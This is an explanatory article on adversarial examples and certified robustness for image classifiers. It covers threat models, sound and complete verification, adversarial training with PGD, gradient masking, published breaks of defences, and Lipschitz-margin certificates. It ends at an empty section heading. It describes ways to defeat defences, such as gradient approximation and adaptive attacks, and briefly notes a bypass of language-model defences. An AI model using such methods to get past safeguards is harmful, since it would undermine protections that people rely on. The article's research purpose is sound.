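# Why defences tested only by attack carry no guarantee against adversarial examples, and what control-theoretic certificates add

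## Adversarial examples and what a robustness guarantee states

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, someone shifts the pixel values of a photograph that a neural network labels correctly by amounts too small to see, and the network then labels it an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced such inputs for every network they studied and named them adversarial examples.

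The problem also has origins in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to break the file, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. This failure in a simple model is a clue to the cause. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave so much like linear functions, whereas earlier researchers had suspected nonlinearity and overfitting.

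Researchers have proposed many defences since then. Most are empirical, meaning that the only evidence for them is the attacks they have survived. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the resulting cycle, in which researchers build a defence against one attack, a new attack gets round it, and they build the next defence against that one. A certificate is a computed proof that no change within the stated limits alters the model's answer at a given input. Some of the mathematics for such proofs comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how disturbances travel through machines, circuits and feedback loops. Control theorists have long studied how to bound the effect of every disturbance up to a given size.

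### Layers, margins and the size of a change

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x and computes y = φ(Wx + b), where the matrix W and the vector b hold numbers learned in training and φ is a simple nonlinear function. The most common φ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the last layer, which usually has no φ, gives one score per class. The predicted class, f(x), is the one with the highest score.

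The margin is the score of the winning class minus that of the runner-up. If "cat" scores 7.1 and "dog" comes second with 5.9, the margin is 1.2, and an attacker who wants a different label has to reduce it to zero.

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.28. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives the same ℓ2 norm, but an ℓ∞ norm 28 times as large.

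The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and it equals W's largest singular value. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. If a layer receives two inputs x and x', its values before φ acts differ by W(x' − x), because b cancels. The length of this difference is at most ‖W‖ times the length of x' − x. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the spectral norm bounds how much one layer can amplify a disturbance. Such a bound is called a Lipschitz constant.

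Szegedy and colleagues made this calculation in 2013 for each layer of AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time. Their bounds for its eight layers with learned weights ranged from 2.75 to 11. They noted that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial example exists, but large bounds leave open whether any do, because the worst case for one layer need not produce the worst case for the next.

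The threat model defines what the attacker may do, usually make any change of size at most ε in a given norm. For colour photographs, a common choice is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by up to eight steps on its 256-level scale. Changes can also be limited in other ways. In the PDF attack, for example, keyword counts may rise but not fall. Threat models often specify the attacker's knowledge too. In *SoK*, a survey of certified methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) assume an attacker who knows the architecture and every parameter, though a proof that covers all permitted inputs holds whatever the attacker knows.

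### One counterexample refutes the claim, and failed attacks do not prove it

Local robustness at an input x, for a threat model of size ε, is the claim:

for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x') = f(x).

The guarantee does not require the label to be correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies it at every x and for every ε. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network which is confidently wrong at x, and has a certificate there, stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues explain that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and if x is an adversarial example, that input may be the correctly classified one.

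Because the guarantee covers every x' within ε of x, a single such x' that receives another label refutes it, and anyone can check this by running the network once. A thousand failed attempts to find such an x' don't prove the guarantee, because it also covers the points nobody tried. With real-valued inputs, there are infinitely many of these. Rounding to the 256 grey levels of a stored image makes the number finite but still too large to test one by one, since moving each of 784 pixels by at most one level already allows about 10³⁷⁴ images.

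Li and colleagues restate the problem as optimisation. Let m be the correct class's smallest lead over its strongest rival anywhere within ε of x. The network is correct and robust at x if m is positive. An attack evaluates the lead only at particular points, so the lowest value it finds is an upper bound on m, whereas a proof must provide a lower bound. If an attack reduces the lead from 1.2 to 0.3 and then gets stuck, it shows that m is at most 0.3, but m could still be −5.

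Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and found adversarial changes, averaging 0.058 per pixel, that made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Testing with that noise alone would therefore have suggested that the network was perfectly robust.

A more purposeful search can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the other classifiers. The attack moved each file in the direction that lowered its "malicious" score fastest, but for the networks this score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards regions full of harmless files, the same networks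 became easier to evade, which showed that the first result was partly due to a weakness in the search.

### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and an ε and tries to determine whether the robustness claim is true. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), it can answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the claim is true whenever it answers "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and answers "violated" only when a violation exists. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, describes the same two properties in terms taken from hypothesis testing, saying that soundness excludes missed violations and completeness excludes false alarms.

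A guarantee requires soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. An attack algorithm amounts to a verifier that can print only "violated" or "unknown". It never wrongly certifies robustness because it never prints "holds". A useful verifier prints "holds" often, and only when the property is true.

Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could certify. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually incomplete. Many compute an outer estimate, a set that contains all the scores the permitted inputs could produce. If the correct class scores highest throughout this set, the robustness claim holds. If it does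 not, the network may be vulnerable or the estimate may be too loose, and the result does not show which.

The certified radius is the size of input change below which a certificate proves that the answer stays the same. Some methods compute this radius directly, while a verifier checks a given ε. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier can still be used to find a radius by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the largest safe ε.

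The rules of the annual competition for these programs emphasise soundness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the tool claiming a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. One set of test problems contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. A verifier that reports "holds" on one of these problems has a bug that the attacks and the other verifiers might otherwise have missed.

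### Two figures that bracket the true one

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model is both correct and robust. Attacks give an upper bound on it, and certificates give a lower bound.

In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, a network mislabels 8 with no attacker present. Attacks find adversarial examples for another 32 and fail on the remaining 60, so the empirical robust accuracy is 60 per cent. A sound verifier then certifies 45 of those 60 and cannot decide the other 15. Certified accuracy, the share of images both classified correctly and certified, is therefore 45 per cent.

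Each of the 40 failures has a concrete input that is misclassified, so true robust accuracy on these images is at most 60 per cent. The 45 certificates prove that it is at least 45 per cent. Where it falls in that range depends on the 15 undecided images. A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and a tighter verifier can only raise the lower one. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) likewise describes the two measures as an overestimate and an underestimate of the same quantity.

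The undecided images can matter a lot. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds of computation for each of 10,000 test images. The last column is the sum of the certified and undecided shares, which is the highest robust accuracy possible.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Upper limit |
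|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, which means the verifier could prove more about it in the time allowed. Either network could still be the more robust one, because the two ranges overlap and the wider network's range reaches higher.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

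For a linear classifier with two classes the two bounds meet. Its margin comes from a single expression, w·x + b, whose sign picks the class. Moving the input by δ changes the expression by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ in size, with ℓ2 norms throughout. To bring the expression to zero, δ must therefore have length at least

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A step of exactly that length along w towards the decision boundary reaches it, so the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. The formula therefore certifies robustness up to that distance and also shows how to construct the best attack.

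Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2). Then w·x + b = 9 + 8 − 5 = 12 and ‖w‖ = 5, so x is 12/5 = 2.4 from the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (1.56, 0.08), since 4.68 + 0.32 − 5 = 0. No change to x shorter than 2.4 alters the answer, and for any ε above 2.4 a counterexample lies just past this boundary point. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the margin from 12 to 120 but leaves the distance at 2.4. The margin therefore measures robustness only when divided by the model's sensitivity, which here is ‖w‖.

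In the ℓ∞ norm the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, here 7, and the distance is 12/7, or about 1.71. This sum tends to grow with the number of inputs, which makes the distance smaller for a given score. Suppose a linear classifier of 784-pixel images has weights of +0.05 or −0.05 throughout, and w·x + b = 0.7 at some image. The absolute weights add up to 39.2, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.7/39.2, about 0.018, which is less than five grey levels out of 255. Each pixel changes the score by less than a thousandth, but all 784 changes are in the same direction and together reduce the score to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness of deep networks to this kind of linear accumulation.

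Brau and colleagues use the linear case to distinguish robustness from certifiability. A model is robust at an input if small changes to the input don't change its answer, and it is certifiable if a computation can establish this. The 784-pixel classifier is perfectly certifiable, since one division returns its exact radius, but at that image the radius is so small that the classifier is not robust by any usual standard. Conversely, a network trained on heavily varied data may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a workable way to prove it. For a deep network, one division no longer gives the exact distance because the boundary bends, and a practical certificate usually gives a radius below the true distance, sometimes far below it.

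## Why withstanding known attacks is not a proof

No simple formula gives the worst permitted input for a deep network, so most defenders search for it. They attack their own network while training it and correct the errors they find. This method, called adversarial training, is one of the most effective empirical defences, but the search can miss the worst input.

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

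Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on an input x with correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9, and about 3 if p is 0.05.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training on the worst permitted version of each input:

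minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

With the weights fixed, the attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the change δ that does the most damage. The defender solves the outer minimisation, looking for weights that keep even that worst-case damage small.

Solving the inner problem exactly would give a guarantee. If the highest loss anywhere within ε of x is below ln 2, about 0.69, then the correct label has a probability above one half at every permitted input, so the network always predicts it. But the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, and no fast method is sure to find the highest.

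### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. It uses the gradient, the list of slopes that tells how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. In the ℓ∞ norm it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input value by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
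4. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then perhaps start again from another random point.

Each round computes x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of size ε.

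PGD works well on the linear classifier from the previous section, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2). Let ε = 2 and α = 0.5, and start at x. Each step lowers both coordinates by 0.5 and reduces the score w·x + b by 3.5, so the score goes from 12 to 8.5, 5, 1.5 and then −2 at (1, 0), where the label flips. A fifth step would reach (0.5, −0.5), outside the permitted square, and the projection returns it to (1, 0). PGD finds this corner, the worst point in the square, because the slope has the same direction everywhere. In a deep network the direction changes from place to place, so the search can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a worse point.

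Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps per image at ε = 8/255. The same network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images, 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. On handwritten digits, at the much larger ε of 0.3, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 89.3 per cent. Testing with only the weaker attack would have given the higher figure.

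### Why training on found examples minimises the wrong side

Let δ̂ be the change that PGD finds. Since δ̂ is only one of the permitted changes,

L(θ, x + δ̂, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The loss at the found example is thus a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the same holds after averaging over the training set. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial training minimises this lower bound. Reducing it doesn't necessarily reduce the worst-case loss. PGD may return an example with a loss of 0.1 while another point within ε has a loss of 3. Training uses only the 0.1, so it has almost nothing left to correct. A guarantee needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because if that bound is below 0.69, the worst-case loss must be too.

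Training against an attack can lower the loss on the examples the attack finds in two ways. The weights may change so that the worst-case loss falls, or so that the attack gets worse at finding the worst case. Both improve the training objective equally. Mądry and colleagues saw the second happen when they trained with FGSM at larger values of ε. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces but showed no robustness to PGD.

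The theoretical argument for the method uses Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient computed at the worst input gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss, which ReLU networks do not have, and an exact maximiser, which PGD does not guarantee. They therefore relied on experiments. In the most thorough, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

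They also acknowledged that isolated peaks with much higher loss could still exist. If the search reaches such a peak from only one millionth of the permitted region, 100,000 random starts will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

### Gradient masking and its three forms

A defence causes gradient masking if the defended network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, whether or not such examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this masking "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes it unavoidable. They distinguish three forms and give a way round each.

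Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation with no usable gradient or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable. The attacker replaces that operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the input, so a gradient computed for one random draw is an unreliable guide to the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a very long computation, for example by feeding a network's output back into it many times, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows too large to use. The attacker can rewrite the problem in other variables so that the gradient does not pass through the long computation.

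A defence that rounds its input is a simple case of shattering. Suppose the same linear classifier rounds both coordinates to the nearest hundredth before computing the score. The output is constant within each square of side 0.01, so its gradient there is zero. At the edges of the squares, the output jumps and has no gradient. PGD computes a gradient of zero and stays at its starting point, however many steps it takes. An evaluator would record that x = (3, 2) had survived PGD at ε = 2.

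Rounding does not change the point (1, 0), so its score is still −2. The ℓ∞ distance from x to the nearest misclassified input was 12/7 (about 1.714) without rounding and is 1.715 with it. The defence has disabled the attack but moved the decision boundary by at most a thousandth.

Random starting points help a little in two dimensions, where about one in a hundred lands in the misclassified corner of the permitted square. With more inputs, they stop helping. The 784-pixel classifier from the previous section had a score of 0.7 and weights of ±0.05. At ε = 0.02, the worst change lowers the score by 0.784, enough to flip the label, whereas independent random changes of up to 0.02 per pixel typically shift it by about 0.016.

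An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it easily. Because rounding barely alters its input, the attacker can keep it in the forward pass but ignore it when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. PGD then takes the same four steps as before and arrives at (1, 0). The attacker could also compare outputs at points farther apart instead of using gradients. Moving the first coordinate from 3 to 2.5 lowers the score by 1.5, which reveals the slope that the rounding had hidden.

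### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues investigated how common this was among serious proposals. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's design, its weights and the defence. They excluded two papers with provable claims and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without such access. They tested each of the nine under the threat model in its own paper, using the whole test set for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

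Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network, and the attack on it succeeded 45 per cent of the time. The following four cases show how far the original results were from the later ones.

| Defence | Form of obfuscation | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
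|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a string of ones and zeros), with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of several image transformations | Shattered | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (moves each image towards more typical ones) | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

The transformations in the second row included bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values. An attacker could defeat it just by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The first row shows the effect of training with a weak inner search. The designers of thermometer encoding had trained their network against an attack adapted to the encoded input, and the network learned to resist that attack. Against the stronger attack, its accuracy was 30 per cent, well below the 47 per cent that Athalye and colleagues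 measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it, an attack allowed unlimited changes still fails on some images, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding had already reported results showing the second sign. Adversarial examples copied from another network lowered the defence's accuracy to 67 per cent, while the supposedly stronger direct attack left it at 80 per cent. Every masking defence known to Athalye and colleagues showed at least one sign, though they cautioned that the list might not cover every case.

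### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

One response was to demand better tests using adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, almost all already tested this way, and circumvented every one.

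The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so even tiny changes to the input make the output jump. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40 and found that the loss fluctuated without steadily rising, because each gradient reflected the loss only within a tiny region. They then smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random displacements around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent.

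Another defence added noise to each input to detect adversarial examples, and rejected the input if its scores changed suspiciously. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even with the noise added. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them.

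A third classifier relied on random sampling and would mislabel an unaltered digit 5 to 10 per cent of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same image repeatedly until it was mislabelled. At a 5 per cent error rate, fourteen attempts give a better than even chance of an error. The designers could fix this by taking more samples, which would slow classification, but their original attacks had not revealed the problem.

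Thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the papers to illustrate different ideas and left out near-duplicates. They did, however, report on every defence they had initially selected. Every defence team but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that one did not reply. The attacks used only existing tools. The earlier evaluations lacked a well-chosen objective to optimise, and the right objective differed from one defence to the next. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

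### AutoAttack, and a defence it misjudged

Croce and Hein (2020) automated as much of the evaluation as they could in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Earlier evaluators had chosen their own step sizes and number of steps, and poor choices made defences look more robust than they were. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and needs no gradient. A defence counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Using different attacks helps because some classifiers resist one type almost entirely, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images.

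AutoAttack made results comparable, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely regarded as the most reliable evaluation. However, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains, RobustBench also lists each defence's best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, because another attack sometimes finds more errors.

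Designers can also build a defence that gets round a fixed test, whether or not they intend to. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined defences that add a dummy class for every real one, so that a ten-class network has twenty outputs. Training steers an adversarially altered image of a cat towards "dummy cat", and the system reports "cat" when "dummy cat" scores highest. Suppose an attack leaves "cat" with a score of 2, "dummy cat" with 5 and "dog" with 1. AutoAttack has achieved its aim of making another output outscore "cat", but it has done so by pushing the image towards "dummy cat", so the system still gives the right answer.

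Yu and colleagues designed an attack with a different goal. It lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together, with more weight on whichever is higher, until a different real class wins. For one defence on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 58.61 per cent after 4,900 steps of AutoAttack. The new attack reduced it to 32.01 per cent in 100 steps and 29.52 per cent in 1,000. (The paper's opening chart gives 56.80 and 26.42 per cent for the same defence, a gap of about the same size.) Two other dummy-class defences lost 26 and 10 points. The gradients were already usable before the goal changed, and more steps towards the old goal would not have revealed the problem.

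Yu and colleagues write at one point that AutoAttack "certifies" the 58.61 per cent, but AutoAttack did not compute a proof, and the true figure was at most about half as high. The pattern extends beyond image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

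### The premise that fails

The reasoning from "it survived strong attacks" to "it is robust" has two premises:

1. If an adversarial example existed within ε of x, a strong attack would find it.
2. Strong attacks found none.

It follows that no adversarial example exists within ε of x. The logic is valid, and the second premise is usually true, since anybody with the code can rerun the attacks. The argument fails at the first premise, because no one has shown that the attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists. The premise is false for the rounded classifier because the search has no slope to follow. It is also false for the classifier with dummy classes, because even a perfect search for the wrong goal may return a harmless input. It can be false for a network without either feature if the adversarial example lies on an isolated peak.

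To prove the first premise for one particular network, a defender would have to show that the part of the neighbourhood the attack didn't visit contains no adversarial examples. This is the original verification problem, which exact methods take exponential time to solve in the worst case.

When a strong attack fails, that can still be evidence that the network is probably robust, just as people often rightly infer from tests that a bridge or drug is probably safe. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the attack was to find an adversarial example if one existed, which is hard to estimate. AutoAttack's success against older defences shows how often it finds errors in designs of those kinds. But the designer of a new defence knows the attack and has usually revised the design until the attack stopped working, so the defence's survival is weaker evidence than the attack's earlier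 record would suggest. The dummy-class defences survived an attack with years of good results and still lost up to half their reported accuracy.

### How adversarial training has held up

One empirical defence, adversarial training, has kept most of its reported robustness. Athalye and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and could not refute the robustness claimed for it. They measured 47 per cent accuracy under attack, close to the 45.8 per cent in the original paper. The only other defence they failed to weaken was a variant of the same method. They noted that the original evaluation had already included all the checks for masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that several elaborate defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone.

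A plausible reason for this is that adversarial training doesn't depend on disabling the attacker's gradient. In the 2017 case, PGD finds adversarial examples for more than half of the images, so the remaining images have withstood a search that has been shown to work on these networks.

Mądry and colleagues compared their position to cryptography, where a system need only resist attackers with limited computing power. They argued that if no gradient-based search can reach the isolated peaks, then resisting PGD amounts to resisting every gradient-based attack. This is a reasonable notion of security, but two things weaken the comparison. Cryptographers typically tie the difficulty of breaking a system to a specific mathematical problem that many people have tried to solve. The claim about PGD is instead a conjecture from experiments on particular networks, and Mądry and colleagues themselves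 said that researchers did not yet understand the computational complexity involved. Attackers can also use methods that do not rely on gradients, such as Square Attack.

Measured accuracy under attack has risen considerably since 2017. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives AutoAttack accuracies of 27 to 64 per cent for robust models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 82 to 94 per cent on unaltered images. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the range is 26 to 64 per cent at the smaller ε of 4/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a higher best result on CIFAR-10, 70.69 per cent, for an adversarially trained network from 2023. The two papers probably cover different selections of models. Even the best models still misclassify about three or four images in every ten under attack, including those they get wrong without one. Robust models also lose some accuracy on unaltered images, 4.8 to 7.8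 points where *VanillaBench* could compare directly matched CIFAR-10 architectures.

This record gives someone who has to deploy an image classifier and expects ℓ∞ attacks strong reason to prefer adversarial training to a new, untested design. They can also expect the next attack of a familiar type to lower the adversarially trained model's measured accuracy by a few points, not to zero. That expectation comes from the method's history, and it applies less well as the threat model changes. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness in other norms.

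Even an accuracy of 64 per cent under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and a lower bound has to come from a certificate.

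## From bounded sensitivity to a certified radius

The simplest certificate for a deep network compares the margin at an input with a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input moves. If the scores cannot change fast enough to close the margin within a distance r, no adversarial example exists within r of that input.

### The margin certificate and its proof

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores for an input x. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

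‖F(x') − F(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x' − x‖ for all inputs x and x',

with ℓ2 norms on both sides. If L = 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the score vector by at most 0.2. The definition applies to the scores and not to the predicted class f(x), which jumps at the decision boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Any network of linear layers and ReLUs has a finite L. The standard attention layers used in language models do not, as Brau and colleagues explain, because they multiply together quantities that all depend on the input.

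Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that if the margin at x is M, no change to x shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

can alter the answer. The proof is short. Suppose class y wins at x, and let j be any rival. A change δ to the input changes y's score by some amount a and j's score by some amount b, so y's lead over j changes by a − b. The lead was at least M to begin with, so it stays positive as long as |a − b| < M. Now

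(a − b)² ≤ (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²),

which gives |a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²). Since a and b are two entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), √(a² + b²) is at most the length of that vector, which is at most L‖δ‖. Therefore |a − b| ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖, and this is below M whenever ‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L). The argument works for every rival, so y still wins.

The √2 appears because an attacker can move two scores at once. Suppose the score vector can move by a length of 1. Lowering the winner's score by 1 reduces the lead by 1. Lowering it by 0.707 and raising the runner-up's by 0.707 is also a move of length 1, but it reduces the lead by 1.414. The factor depends on the norm. If we measure both the input and the scores in the ℓ∞ norm, every score can move by the full L‖δ‖, so the divisor is 2L, with L also measured in that norm.

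The photograph that scored 7.1 for "cat" and 5.9 for "dog" has a margin of 1.2. If L = 2, its certified radius is 1.2/2.83, or about 0.42. A change of length 0.42 moves the score vector by at most 0.84. At worst, "cat" falls by 0.594 to 6.506 and "dog" rises by the same amount to 6.494, so "cat" still scores higher. If the photograph has 28 × 28 grey pixels, the certificate covers a change of 0.42 to one pixel, or a change of 0.015 (just under four grey levels out of 255) to each of the 784 pixels at once.

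The factor √2 can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. The linear classifier from the first section has w = (3, 4) and w·x + b = 12 at x = (3, 2), where the true distance to the boundary is 2.4. If one class gets the score w·x + b and the other always gets 0, then L = 5 and the certificate gives 12/(√2 · 5), or about 1.70. The radius is too small because the factor √2 allows for a rise in the second score, which is fixed at 0. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that avoids this loss by bounding each lead directly. Let w_y and w_j be the last layer's weights for classes y and j, and let L_sub be the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before it. The lead over j then falls by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ · L_sub · ‖δ‖. The linear classifier has no earlier layers, so L_sub = 1 and this version certifies the full distance of 2.4.

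### Multiplying the layers' norms

The certificate stays valid if an upper bound replaces L, although the radius shrinks. The easiest upper bound comes from multiplication. If one layer stretches differences by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so for a network with K layers

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

For ten layers, each with spectral norm 3, the bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A margin of 1.2 then gives a certified radius of about 0.000014. One grey level is 0.0039, about 270 times that radius, so the certificate cannot rule out that changing one pixel by one grey level flips the label. Matching the radius of 0.42 would require a margin of about 35,000.

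The product of the layer norms is usually far larger than the network's Lipschitz constant because, as Szegedy and colleagues noted, the input change that one layer amplifies most may not be the one that the next layer amplifies most. Suppose the odd-numbered layers of a ten-layer network triple the first coordinate and divide the second by three, while the even-numbered layers do the reverse. Every layer has norm 3, but each pair of layers cancels out, so the network only replaces negative inputs with zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, while the product bound is 3^10 = 59,049.

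Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the gap on small trained networks with only two inputs, where a search over a fine grid finds the steepest slope quite accurately.

| Layers | Product of norms | Constant found by grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

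The true constant hardly grows with depth until the last row, while the product grows almost six-hundredfold. For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 36 million. They thought the true constant was probably well below that, but AlexNet has too many inputs for a grid search.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how this affects the certificates of an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits. The median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one grey level in nine pixels. An attack found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.97, about 80 times the certified radius. They estimated that the layer-by-layer bound was 40 times the network's actual Lipschitz constant, which accounts for most of the gap. They based their estimate of the actual constant on the steepest slopes they could find, so 40 may be somewhat too high.

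### Computing the exact constant

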